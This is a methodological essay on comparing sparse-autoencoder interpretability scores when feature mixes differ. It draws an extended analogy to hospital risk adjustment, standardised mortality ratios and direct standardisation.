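*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports scores for two groups of features in eight models. Massive activations are a few activity values far larger than the rest, and they can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variation along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features, so each training run finds a different one. These features make up only about 1% of those in use, but in the most affected models they take the top places when features are ranked by how much worse the model predicts text after researchers set each one to zero.

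Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called bypass, which removes the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adds it back afterwards. To compare bypass with standard training, they took the 100 most damaging features and 100 random features from each dictionary. Qwen2.5-32B explained the features and Mistral Small 24B scored the explanations, and then the two models swapped roles. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether a feature is active, with the standard dictionary first and the bypass dictionary second.

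| Model | Most damaging, Qwen explains | Random, Qwen explains | Most damaging, Mistral explains | Random, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.727 | 0.753 / 0.757 | 0.665 / 0.715 | 0.714 / 0.720 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 / 0.737 | 0.723 / 0.737 | 0.626 / 0.708 | 0.704 / 0.704 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 / 0.732 | 0.773 / 0.755 | 0.669 / 0.743 | 0.734 / 0.755 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 / 0.757 | 0.812 / 0.799 | 0.645 / 0.737 | 0.791 / 0.766 |
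| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.722 | 0.789 / 0.818 | 0.586 / 0.699 | 0.764 / 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.742 | 0.819 / 0.805 | 0.831 / 0.733 | 0.783 / 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 / 0.760 | 0.832 / 0.806 | 0.789 / 0.751 | 0.786 / 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 / 0.768 | 0.833 / 0.801 | 0.728 / 0.757 | 0.777 / 0.746 |

In the standard dictionaries of GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, the most damaging features score 0.16 to 0.28 lower than the random ones when Qwen explains the features, and in GPT-2 the damaging features score slightly worse than guessing. When Mistral explains the features, the difference shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.18, and for GPT-2 it falls from 0.28 to 0.05. How difficult a category is therefore depends a lot on which models explain and score the features.

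Damaging and random features score about the same in the Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the damaging ones score higher with both explainers. Llama's massive activations occur mostly at the first position in a text, and the features that rebuild them are active almost nowhere else. That might make these features easy to describe, although Delisle and Tan don't test this explanation.

They also repeated the test with harder negatives, passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. The damaging features in standard dictionaries then score lower than random features in every model except Llama, whichever model writes the explanations. In Llama, they outscore random features by more than before, by 0.105 when Qwen writes the explanations and 0.088 when Mistral does, so neither group is harder to explain in every model.

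In two of the models, the better training method depends on which features the researchers score. For Pythia-6.9B, with Qwen explaining, bypass scores 0.19 higher than the standard method on the most damaging features and 0.013 lower on random ones. Bypass would therefore have the higher average if the damaging features made up more than about 6% of the weight. With Mistral explaining, the threshold is about 21%. The 100 most damaging features are only about 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384, so the standard method scores higher on a plain random sample.

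The pattern is the same in Gemma-2-9B with both explainers, but the 95% intervals for bypass's lead on damaging features include zero. The evidence that the standard method is better on random features is weak, because the differences are small and Delisle and Tan give no intervals for them. The evidence for bypass's lead on damaging features in Pythia-6.9B is much stronger, with an interval of 0.139 to 0.237 when Qwen is the explainer.

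### Functions with known answers

With real features, nobody knows the correct explanation. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*FIND*, 2023) avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 functions and asking language models to work out what they do. Entity functions return a high value for words related to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Relation functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Other functions are numeric or edit strings of letters.

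To score a description of an entity or relation, an evaluator model reads it and picks out the matching example from three, so guessing gives about 0.33. Schwettmann and colleagues compared three methods. An agent chooses its own inputs and revises its hypothesis as it goes. A non-interactive method describes a fixed set of examples. The combined method gives the agent the same examples to start from. With GPT-4, the success rates were:

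| Function type | Agent | Fixed examples | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Relations are easier than entities for the agent, but harder for the method with fixed examples. Base difficulty is supposed to depend only on the category, but here the harder category changes with the method. The reversal seems to arise because the agent has to search for inputs. Agents tended to begin with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. The fixed examples included two related to the function, which revealed much of the answer.

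Which method wins also depends on the mix of relations and entities. The agent leads by 0.04 on relations and trails by 0.33 on entities, so it would have the higher combined average only if relations made up more than about 89% of the functions. With GPT-3.5, the fixed examples did better on both types, so the agent would have lost with any mix.

*FIND* also shows how much the test affects apparent difficulty. The GPT-4 agent scored 0.23 on string functions when it had to write code that reproduced the output exactly, and 0.82 when the evaluator matched its description to examples. Compared with the 0.56 for entities, strings look harder on the first test and easier on the second. Within the types, functions that combine several operations were usually harder to explain than simple ones.

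The 2023 models are long out of date, but a newer paper also compares an agent with a simpler method. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *FIND*, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on model components involved in six tasks that researchers had already analysed. An agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as a single pass over a fixed set of results. The paper reports results for each task separately, but a task's score isn't a clean measure of its difficulty, because Claude showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues.

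### A hand check of 50 features

Scores can also miss difficulties that a person would notice. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post from the SPAR research programme, checked delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They wanted explanations to be accurate, short and clear about their scope, and to mention any clear effect on the model's output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed:

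- 7 were too broad or too narrow
- 7 described the input of features that seemed to be about the model's output
- 3 were unclear or too long
- 2 were factually wrong

Most of these are types of failure, not types of feature. The exception is output features, which are better described by what they make the model more likely to write than by the text that activates them. One of them makes words related to applications more likely. A human explanation of this effect scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Output features are hard to explain well but can be easy to score well on, so they don't necessarily lower an average score.

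Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found that a feature's input and output often have different meanings. This was true of 70.7% of the 215 features of the same model for which they had good descriptions of both, though the two meanings were usually related. For instance, a feature that is active on words about tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Parkhamchuk and Payne put the share of output features at only about 15%, but they used a narrower definition, counting only features whose input descriptions were misleading.

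Parkhamchuk and Payne also scored 27 features with three sets of explanations, written by delphi, by an agent with tools for testing hypotheses, and by human experts. They grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activity that falls on its most common token. The scores are averages of detection, fuzzing and a third score based on text embeddings:

| Token concentration | Features | Delphi | Agent | Human |
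|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| All | 27 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |

Features whose activity is spread over many tokens score lower with all three methods, which fits the results of Heap and colleagues. With delphi, the least concentrated features score 13 percentage points lower than the most concentrated. The post says that the gap between the methods also grows as features become more diffuse, but the table doesn't show this. The gap between delphi and the human experts is 19.5 points for the most concentrated features and 16.7 for the least.

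The agent beats delphi only on the most concentrated features, which are 5 of the 27. If these features made up more than about 60% of the sample and the other categories kept their relative sizes, the agent would score higher overall. Most of the categories have five features, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. The comparison is therefore more useful as an example of the calculation than as a finding about agents.

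The human experts' low scores probably reflect the test more than their understanding. The experts tried to cover weak activity and exceptions in their explanations, and the scorer handled such qualifications badly. For a feature active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the human explanation listed all three and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. One expert who labelled features for *DECODE* (2026) ignored the scores, believing that they reflected how ambiguous the activating passages were rather than how faithful the explanation was.

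### Abstract features

In earlier work on a small model, Anthropic's researchers concentrated on features that corresponded to a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and calculated how likely those tokens were when the feature was active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) say in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this technique does not extend to more abstract features. For the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, they had another language model rate how well passages fitted an explanation, from 0 to 3.

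They demonstrated these ratings on four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose features with straightforward interpretations to make the automated analysis more reliable, and said the four were not representative of the dictionary. They said other features with more abstract or nuanced meanings were harder to assess quantitatively. One of those features is active on many kinds of coding error, from misspelled variables to division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

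Templeton and colleagues had particular trouble measuring whether a feature is reliably active on text that fits its explanation. The test needs unbiased examples of the concept, and the feature may represent something narrower than the explanation suggests. They say the problem gets harder as features become more abstract, but they don't compare scores for abstract and concrete features, so this is expert testimony, not a measurement of difficulty. The choice of four easy features is a clearer warning, because if people judge a method by its best-known examples, it will look better than it is on average.

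### Layer, frequency and concept type

Heap and colleagues found that scores generally fell with layer depth in the three smallest Pythia models but not in Pythia-1B. Scores also fell with depth in randomised versions of the smaller models, even though the features in those versions did not become more complex, as measured by token entropy. Token entropy is therefore unlikely to fully explain the fall.

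One method's lead over another can also depend on the layer and on how the two are matched for comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that learned features beat the baselines most clearly in early layers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary autoencoders with end-to-end ones, which are trained to preserve what the model computes later on, using about 200 features from each dictionary of GPT-2 small. When the paired dictionaries had about the same number of active features, their explanation scores did not differ. When they degraded the model's predictions by a similar amount, the end-to-end dictionaries scored higher in layers 2 and 6 but not in layer 10. Averaging over the three layers would obscure that difference.

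The largest differences between concept types come from the protein model Boltz-1. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* took a list of known biological concepts, found the feature that best matched each one without using explanations, and measured the match by F1. The average F1 was 0.84 for amino acid identity, 0.67 for local protein shape and 0.21 for biological function.

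In the same study's intruder-detection test, 14 of the 25 features that were active mostly on a single amino acid passed, compared with only 3 of the other 116. This is the protein equivalent of single-token features being easy, but the judge's instructions may have exaggerated the gap, because they directed the judge to start from the identity of the amino acids. A simple rule that used only the highlighted amino acids did slightly better than the judge.

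How often a feature is active also matters, though not in a consistent direction. The Boltz-1 study tested whether features that reappear in separate training runs are easier to interpret. A first sample of features showed no effect. The researchers then sampled only fairly low-frequency features, and 9 of the 17 reproducible features passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of the other 124. Since they chose the frequency band after the null result, the size of the effect needs checking on new features.

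Very frequent features can be easy to explain. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an autoencoder with 2,048 features, 512 of which are active on each token, so the average feature is active on a quarter of all tokens. Many of its features follow dense token patterns that are trivial to explain, which makes the dictionary easy to explain on average. The paper does not make comparisons within categories.

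### How much the mix can vary

The settings of a dictionary can also change its feature mix. Delisle and Tan altered only the training objective of a 3,072-feature TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of the activities. The number of features partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, while the reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. These features also changed in character, since 72% of them reappeared in other training runs, compared with 3% before. They may therefore have become easier to explain, but Delisle and Tan don't report explanation scores for them.

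Dictionaries also divide the same concept in different ways. An expert working with *DECODE* found one feature active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". Each explanation was accurate, and the expert noticed the odd boundary only when reading them side by side. A dictionary that splits off many words like this would gain easy-to-explain single-token features without describing the model any better.

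Filtering a dictionary after training can change its mix of feature types. In the Boltz-1 study, keeping only the features that reappeared in other training runs retained 6 of 7 interpretable features that track one amino acid through much of the data, but only 3 of 10 that are active on an amino acid in particular contexts. The removed features included three that detect zinc-binding sites. With 17 features, the difference is only borderline significant, but a difference in this direction would make a filtered dictionary look easier to explain.

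Two methods can be scored on different samples of features even when the features come from the same dictionary. Liu and colleagues compared their explanation agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code scored 94.0% on describing what activates a feature, and their own agent scored 91.4%. Claude Code was scored on only 25 features, because it was expensive to run, and their agent on 100, so the 2.6-point lead might come from the sample. The 100 features include equal numbers from five layers of the model, so the layers at least have equal weight in their agent's average.

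### Has anyone found a reversal?

No known published comparison of interpretability methods has one method leading in every category but trailing in the aggregate. This is weak evidence that such reversals don't happen, since very few papers report both the score and the number of features in each category. The studies of massive activations, *FIND* and the 27 Gemma features all contain cases where different methods lead in different categories. In those cases the aggregate winner depends on how the categories are weighted, but they aren't reversals because neither method leads in every category.

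The closest example to a reversal is a correlation in the Boltz-1 study. Across 735 features, each the best match for some concept in some layer, those that reappeared in other training runs tended to match their concepts better, with a correlation of 0.51. Within each of the three concept types, the correlation was only between 0.09 and 0.19. Amino-acid features are both easy to match and likely to reappear, so combining the types made the relationship look much stronger than it is within any of them. The correlation stayed positive within each type, and the study compared features rather than methods, but the distortion likewise comes from combining feature types that differ in difficulty.

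Among the 27 Gemma features, those with a token concentration of at least 0.2 score about 11 percentage points higher than the rest, averaged over delphi and the agent. If two dictionaries had this gap and their shares of concentrated features differed by 20 percentage points, the difference in mix alone would produce a lead of about 2 points. To produce a lead of 10 points, the shares would have to differ by about 90 percentage points.

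## How hospitals are compared when their patients differ in risk

Health researchers have dealt with a similar problem since the nineteenth century. Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so a hospital's overall death rate depends on its patients as well as its care. A hospital corresponds to an interpretability method, its patients to features, and a patient's risk of dying to the difficulty of explaining a feature. Researchers have identified where the usual corrections for risk fail, and at least one team has checked a correction against random assignment.

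### Nightingale's tables and the 1986 lists

In 1863 Florence Nightingale published figures showing higher death rates in London hospitals than in provincial ones. Lisa Iezzoni describes the response in her chapter of Smith, Mossialos and colleagues' *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement*. One critic objected that the farm labourers in a country hospital probably had rheumatism and sore legs, and that comparing them with the sickly mechanics of Soho and Southwark was unsound. Others pointed out that many provincial hospitals refused patients who were dying or had consumption or fevers, while city hospitals took everyone.

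In March 1986 the agency that ran Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, published hospital death rates for the first time. It listed 142 hospitals with significantly more deaths than predicted and 127 with significantly fewer. The most extreme was a hospice for the terminally ill, where 87.6% of the Medicare patients had died, compared with a prediction of 22.5%. The predictions were supposed to allow for differences between patients, but they had not accounted for these patients being terminally ill.

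The agency published a better analysis of 5,971 hospitals in December 1987. It sorted patients into 17 diagnostic categories and estimated their risks separately in each. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found the categories too broad in *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988). Even after the agency had revised them, the death rates of individual diagnoses ranged from 4.6% to 100% within "severe trauma" and from 0 to 54.5% within "cancer". Adjusting by category accounts for how a hospital's patients are spread across the categories, but not for which diagnoses they have within each one. If a hospital treats mostly the deadlier diagnoses in a category, its expected death rate comes out too low and the hospital looks worse than it is.

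### Observed and expected deaths

Risk adjustment usually has three steps:

1. Researchers fit a statistical model, often a logistic regression, to a reference population such as all the patients in a country. The model predicts each patient's risk of dying from characteristics such as age, diagnosis and earlier hospital admissions.
2. They add up the predicted risks of one hospital's patients. Three patients with risks of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, for example, add 0.42 expected deaths.
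3. They divide the hospital's observed deaths by its expected deaths.

The result is the standardised mortality ratio (SMR). A hospital with an SMR of 1.2 had 20% more deaths than its patients would have had at the reference rates.

If patients fall into a few risk categories, the formula is easy to write out. Let $n_{hk}$ be the number of patients in category $k$ at hospital $h$, $r_{hk}$ their death rate, and $R_k$ the reference death rate for that category. Then

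$$\mathrm{SMR}_h=\frac{\sum_k n_{hk}\,r_{hk}}{\sum_k n_{hk}\,R_k}$$

This is indirect standardisation. It applies the reference rates to each hospital's own mix of patients. Direct standardisation applies each hospital's own rates to one common mix, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

$$D_h=\sum_k w_k\,r_{hk}$$

Dividing $D_h$ by $\sum_k w_k R_k$, the reference rate for the same mix, gives a ratio called the comparative mortality figure.

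### Identical care, different SMRs

Both methods correct for the mix of patients, but only direct standardisation lets two hospitals be compared with each other. Suppose two hospitals provide identical care, and each loses 1% of its low-risk patients and 20% of its high-risk ones. The reference death rates are 2% for low-risk patients and 20% for high-risk ones. Hospital L treats mostly low-risk patients, and Hospital H treats mostly high-risk ones.

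| | Hospital L | Hospital H |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900 | 100 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 900 |
| Observed deaths | 9 + 20 = 29 | 1 + 180 = 181 |
| Crude death rate | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| Expected deaths | 18 + 20 = 38 | 2 + 180 = 182 |
| SMR | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Directly standardised rate, equal weights | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The SMR is a big improvement on the crude rate, but it still makes L look much better than H. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the SMR as an average. With $E_{hk}=n_{hk}R_k$ for the expected deaths in a category and $E_h$ for their total,

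$$\mathrm{SMR}_h=\sum_k \frac{E_{hk}}{E_h}\cdot\frac{r_{hk}}{R_k}$$

Both hospitals have half the reference death rate for low-risk patients and the reference rate for high-risk ones, so the ratios in this average are 0.5 and 1 for both, but the weights differ. Low-risk patients account for 18 of L's 38 expected deaths but only 2 of H's 182, so good care of low-risk patients lowers L's SMR a lot and H's hardly at all.

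Each SMR is a correct comparison of one hospital with the reference population, but it is a mistake to compare the two SMRs with each other. If H's death rates fell to 0.8% for low-risk patients and 18% for high-risk patients, H would be safer than L for both groups, but its SMR would be 0.89, still higher than L's 0.76. The directly standardised rates would be in the right order, at 9.4% for H and 10.5% for L.

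The problem disappears if each hospital's death rates are the same multiple of the reference rates in every category. If L and H both lost 1% of low-risk and 10% of high-risk patients, both would have an SMR of 0.5. But assuming a constant multiple is a strong assumption, since it rules out a hospital that is good with one kind of patient and average with another.

### Five requirements for a fair measure

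The statistician Udny Yule warned in 1934 that indirect standardisation was safe only for comparing single pairs of populations, such as one hospital and the reference. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, turned such warnings into five requirements and worked out which ones the SMR meets. Which ones it meets depends on whether the reference rates come from a separate set of data (external standardisation) or from the hospitals being compared, usually as an average (internal standardisation).

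| Requirement | Meaning | SMR, external | SMR, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | A higher death rate in any category the hospital treats always raises the measure | Met | Not met |
| Case-mix insensitivity | A change in the patient mix alone does not affect the measure | Not met | Not met |
| Scale insensitivity | A change in the hospital's size alone does not affect the measure | Met | Not met |
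| Equivalence principle | Hospitals with the same death rates in every category, or the same deviations from the expected rates, get the same value | Not met | Not met |
| Dominance principle | A hospital that is at least as good in every category and better in one ranks higher | Not met | Not met |

One of their examples shows how the reference rates can determine the ranking. Two hospitals each have 5 patients in one risk group and lose 10% of them. In a second group, the better hospital loses 15% of 15 patients and the worse one loses 20% of 5, and the reference rate is 10%. If the reference rate for the first group is also 10%, the better hospital has an SMR of 1.38 and the worse one 1.50. If it is 20%, the SMRs are 1.10 and 1.00, so the worse hospital ranks better even though both hospitals have the same patients and death rates as before.

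Internal standardisation has further problems because each hospital is part of its own reference. In another example, a hospital triples in size while its death rates and patient mix stay the same. Its SMR falls from 1.47 to 1.21, and it now ranks ahead of a hospital that previously had a lower SMR.

The SMR also violates strict monotonicity, because it can fall when a hospital's death rate rises. In a third example, one hospital treats 80 of the 100 patients in a category. As the death rate of those 80 patients rises from 0 to 100%, the hospital's SMR falls from 1.35 to 1.27, because their deaths raise the expected rate as well as the observed one. This can happen only to a hospital that already has an SMR above 1 and treats a large share of some category. Roessler and colleagues recommend external standardisation where possible.

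A directly standardised rate with fixed positive weights meets all five requirements, provided that every hospital has patients in every category. This condition is hard to meet in practice because hospital studies often use many risk categories. Roessler and colleagues point out that direct standardisation may then give very large weights to a handful of patients, or be undefined because a hospital has no patients in some category. If Hospital L had only five high-risk patients, one death more or less would move its standardised rate by 10 percentage points.

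### How large the error is in practice

Roessler and colleagues used only hypothetical examples. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* (Evans, Seaton and Manktelow, 2013) estimated the size of the error from real data on 7,243 very premature babies in 11 UK neonatal units. Three were Network Neonatal Units, which provide full intensive care, and eight were Local Neonatal Units, which provide only some short-term intensive care. Crude death rates ranged from 3.0% to 16.3%, and SMRs from 0.54 to 1.28.

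To isolate the effect of the patient mix, they estimated how a baby's risk of death in one unit depended on its characteristics, then applied those risks to the babies in a second unit. This gave the number of deaths the second unit would have had if it had provided the same care as the first, as far as death rates can measure care. They then calculated both units' SMRs and divided one by the other. If SMRs were comparable, this ratio would always be 1.

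The ratios ranged from 0.79 to 1.68. They stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 among the three Network units, which treat similar babies, but ranged from 0.79 to 1.56 among the Local units. Evans and colleagues call this a form of Simpson's paradox.

The highest ratios are probably too high. They came from applying the risks of Unit D, which are unreliable because they were estimated from only 236 babies and 11 deaths. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that small units may have led them to overestimate the error. The risks of Unit I were close to the reference risks, and the ratios based on them were all between 0.99 and 1.01, despite the differences in mix. The error occurs only when the mix differs and the pattern of death rates also departs from the reference.

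For the same reason, the overlap between two units' mixes was a poor warning sign. Evans and colleagues measured overlap by sorting babies into six bands of predicted survival, taking the smaller of the two units' shares in each band, and adding these up. Identical mixes score 1, and hospitals L and H would score 0.2. Five pairs of units had SMRs that differed by more than 20% despite an overlap above 0.9.

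### Ranking or screening

In *Simpson's paradox: how performance measurement can fail even with perfect risk adjustment*, Marang-van de Mheen and Shojania (2014) observe that efforts to measure quality by outcomes often get stuck in debates over whether the adjustment for patient mix is adequate. Better risk prediction wouldn't have helped with hospitals L and H, whose SMRs differ even though the reference risks are exactly right.

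Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, make the more basic objection that most hospital deaths are not preventable, so the few that are make a weak signal in a lot of noise. They call it naive to think that risk adjustment solves this. If 5% of the deaths at a typical hospital are preventable, a hospital with twice as many preventable deaths would have an SMR of only 1.05. An error of a few percent in the predicted risks could hide that difference or create one where there is none. Such errors are plausible, since Iezzoni found that different risk-adjustment methods ranked the same hospitals differently.

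One reply is that people can still use adjusted death rates to decide which hospitals to investigate. In 1987, the Medicare agency said that the gap between observed and expected deaths did not directly measure quality, but could guide the people responsible for checking on hospitals. In England, a high death rate led the regulator to investigate the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust.

Some evidence suggests that screening hospitals by death rate picks up real differences in care. Dubois and colleagues compared hospitals with unusually high and unusually low death rates in *Hospital inpatient mortality. Is it a predictor of quality?* (1987). The high-mortality hospitals had sicker patients, which explains part of the gap. But when they projected the results onto a standard group of patients with three conditions, they estimated that 5.7% would die preventable deaths in the high-mortality hospitals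 and 3.2% in the low-mortality ones. They still wanted confirmation before anyone used death rates for screening.

I think there is a fairly good case for screening hospitals this way but a poor one for ranking them. Screening can tolerate false alarms because someone checks them, whereas a published league table has no follow-up check.

### Matching patients instead of modelling them

Doctors often doubt that the calculation behind an SMR has allowed for everything. Template matching instead compares patients with similar patients in other hospitals. Researchers draw up a representative list of patients, called a template, then find similar patients in every hospital and compare their outcomes. *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance* (2020) uses a template of 300 hospital stays to compare US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Because every hospital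 has to match the same list, this is in effect direct standardisation, and it has the same weakness that some hospitals don't have enough of the right patients. The researchers left out rare diagnoses and hospitals with fewer than 900 eligible stays. They also tried five templates, one for each level of critical care.

A newer variant takes the sample from the hospital under evaluation and looks for similar patients at other hospitals. This makes good matches easier to find, but it again evaluates each hospital on its own mix of patients, so two hospitals' results are no more comparable with each other than two SMRs are.

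McGrath, Takamine and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, credibility, and usability of hospital-specific template matching*, tested whether hospital leaders understood this variant better than the usual regression reports. They showed 84 leaders of VA hospitals reports on hypothetical hospitals, with the method chosen at random. The leaders correctly judged whether mortality was above average, average or below average in 81.8% of the matching reports and 56.5% of the regression reports. Most of the difference came from hospitals with average mortality, for which the leaders read 74% of the matching reports correctly but only 32% of the regression reports. Only about a fifth of the invited leaders took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the rest. In interviews, leaders said they would use either kind of report as a prompt for closer investigation, like a "check oil light".

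In *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) had enough data, from 2.6 million Medicare patients, to match very closely. For each surgical patient in a hospital, they found 10 similar patients from typical hospitals and another 10 from well-resourced ones. They matched on 200 characteristics and almost always required the same procedure, so they compared pancreas removals only with other pancreas removals. One hospital did mainly general surgery and nearly half of another's operations were orthopaedic, so each got a control group with the same mix of operations as its own patients.

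Of the 20 largest hospitals in Pennsylvania, five had significantly higher mortality than their matched controls and two had significantly lower. Silber and colleagues also report results by type of surgery and for patients with and without dangerous combinations of illnesses, because a hospital may do well with one group and poorly with another.

They matched a third set of controls from hospitals with similar resources, but did not use it for grading. Poor results are still poor even if a lack of resources explains them. The controls used for grading should therefore resemble the hospital's patients, but need not come from similar hospitals.

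### A check against random assignment

These methods can adjust only for what researchers have recorded about patients. Measuring how much they miss requires a group of people who were assigned to health plans at random. Louisiana created such a group when it moved its Medicaid programme, public insurance for people on low incomes, to private managed-care plans. According to Medical Xpress' *Risk adjusted performance measures may not be an accurate measure* (2022), 94,972 people in one region did not choose a plan, and the state randomly assigned them to one of five. Another 42,961 chose among the same five.

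Jacob Wallace and colleagues at Yale used the randomly assigned group as a benchmark. Random assignment had given the five plans similar members, so spending differences between plans in this group should reflect the plans themselves. The researchers then checked whether risk-adjusted figures for people who had chosen their plans showed the same differences.

*Findings from Yale University School of Public Health* (InsuranceNewsNet, 2022) reprints the abstract of a study that compared health plans' scores among people who had chosen them with their scores among people randomly assigned to them. A plan's score was its annual spending per member minus the average plan's. The two scores differed by $67 on average, or 4.2% of mean spending. Risk adjustment reduced this discrepancy to $62, removing only about 7% of what it was supposed to remove. Adding social factors made little difference, and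 most of the other performance measures had similar problems.

Part of the remaining discrepancy might be real, if plans have different effects on people who choose them than on people who don't. Hannah Neprash, a health economist writing for Tradeoffs (2022), also notes that the study covers one state and one adjustment algorithm. But she points out that a discrepancy of nearly 4% is large in an industry with profit margins of around 3%.

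This failure differs from the one at hospitals L and H, where the risk categories are perfect but the weights are wrong, so direct standardisation solves the problem. In Louisiana, the adjustment lacked information about the people, and changing the weights would not supply it.

### Where features resemble patients

The same calculation works for dictionaries. In the invented example, dictionary A scored higher than B on both single-token and contextual features but had a lower overall mean, 0.75 against 0.84. Indirect standardisation divides each dictionary's mean score by the mean expected for its mix of features. Pooling the two samples gives reference scores of 0.91 for single-token features and 0.68 for contextual ones, so the expected means are 0.726 for A and 0.864 for B. The ratios are then 1.03 for A and 0.97 for B. A higher ratio is better here, unlike with deaths, so standardisation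 ranks A above B.

It also understates A's lead, giving about 6% where direct standardisation with equal weights gives 10%. Most of the contextual features in the pool come from A, the better dictionary, so the pooled data make contextual features look easier to explain than they are. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer found a similar problem in a 2019 simulation study, *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated*. Several common adjustment methods ranked hospitals less accurately when the better hospitals treated either sicker or healthier patients.

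The SMR's other faults also apply to interpretability scores. Suppose two dictionaries had A's and B's mixes of features, but both scored 0.90 on single-token features and 0.60 on contextual ones. If the external reference scores for those two types were 0.90 and 0.50, the dictionaries' ratios would be 1.14 and 1.02.

Interpretability researchers have less reason to accept these faults, because direct standardisation is easier for them than for hospitals. Researchers who find only five contextual features in a sample can usually draw more from a dictionary of thousands, whereas a hospital with only five high-risk patients can't add more. Direct standardisation fails only if a dictionary has almost no features of some kind, or if the categories are so narrow that many are empty.

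Exclusions can distort both kinds of comparison. When the UK began paying family doctors for performance in 2004, practices could leave certain patients out of their figures. Iezzoni's chapter reports no sign of widespread abuse, but 91 practices (1.1%) excluded more than 15% of their patients. Filtering features can unintentionally distort comparisons in the same way.

Explainers are easier to compare fairly than hospitals because two explainers can explain the same feature, while two hospitals can't treat the same patient from the same starting point. If both explainers explain every feature in a shared set, the features they are scored on match exactly in every characteristic, including those nobody has recorded. Random assignment would balance these characteristics only on average.

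### Where the resemblance breaks down

Hospitals differ from dictionaries mainly in that patients exist before they reach a hospital, while a dictionary's features are created by training. It makes sense to ask how Hospital L's patients would have done in Hospital H, and risk adjustment is an attempt to answer that. But a feature of dictionary A may have no counterpart in dictionary B. Nobody can assign features to dictionaries at random, so there is no equivalent of the Louisiana check. Researchers could look for similar features in both dictionaries, much as Silber and colleagues look for similar patients, but the comparison would then leave out features that appear in only one dictionary.

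The training method also partly determines the mix of features. It can fill a dictionary with single-token features, and adjusting for the mix would hide that. A hospital doesn't determine how old its patients are, but it can cause some of the complications that arise during treatment, so adjusting for those creates a smaller version of the same problem.

Interpretability also has no stable equivalent of the reference death rate. Death is the same outcome in every hospital, and researchers can estimate its risk from millions of patients. The difficulty of a feature category changes with the explainer and scorer, as it did in Delisle and Tan's results. Reference scores from one study are therefore a poor guide to expected scores in another, unless both used the same explainer, scorer and test.

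## Choosing feature categories and measuring their difficulty

Kitagawa's decomposition gives an answer for any set of categories, including ones that have nothing to do with difficulty. To correct a comparison for feature mix, the categories should meet five requirements:

1. Researchers fix them before seeing any scores.
2. Their definition doesn't use the explanations under test.
3. Their definition applies to every method in the comparison.
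4. Some of them are harder to explain than others.
5. Each one contains enough features for a reliable mean score.

### What goes wrong without them

Researchers who choose categories after seeing the scores tend to find a split that separates high scores from low ones partly by luck. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, features active mostly on one amino acid passed the intruder test far more often than the rest. The researchers proposed this split after noticing the pattern in the same 141 features, and they describe the comparison as exploratory. The gap will probably be smaller in new features.

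Some category definitions fit only one of the methods being compared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, train autoencoders that average the model's activity over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding it. Their features are active on whole passages, so they have no activating tokens to count and can't fit a category such as "single-token". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts features by simple rules based on the tokens and positions where a feature is active and the tokens that come before. These rules have the advantage of needing no explanation text. But one of the four categories also depends on whether the 30 neurons behind a feature are active together, and the features of an ordinary autoencoder have no such group.

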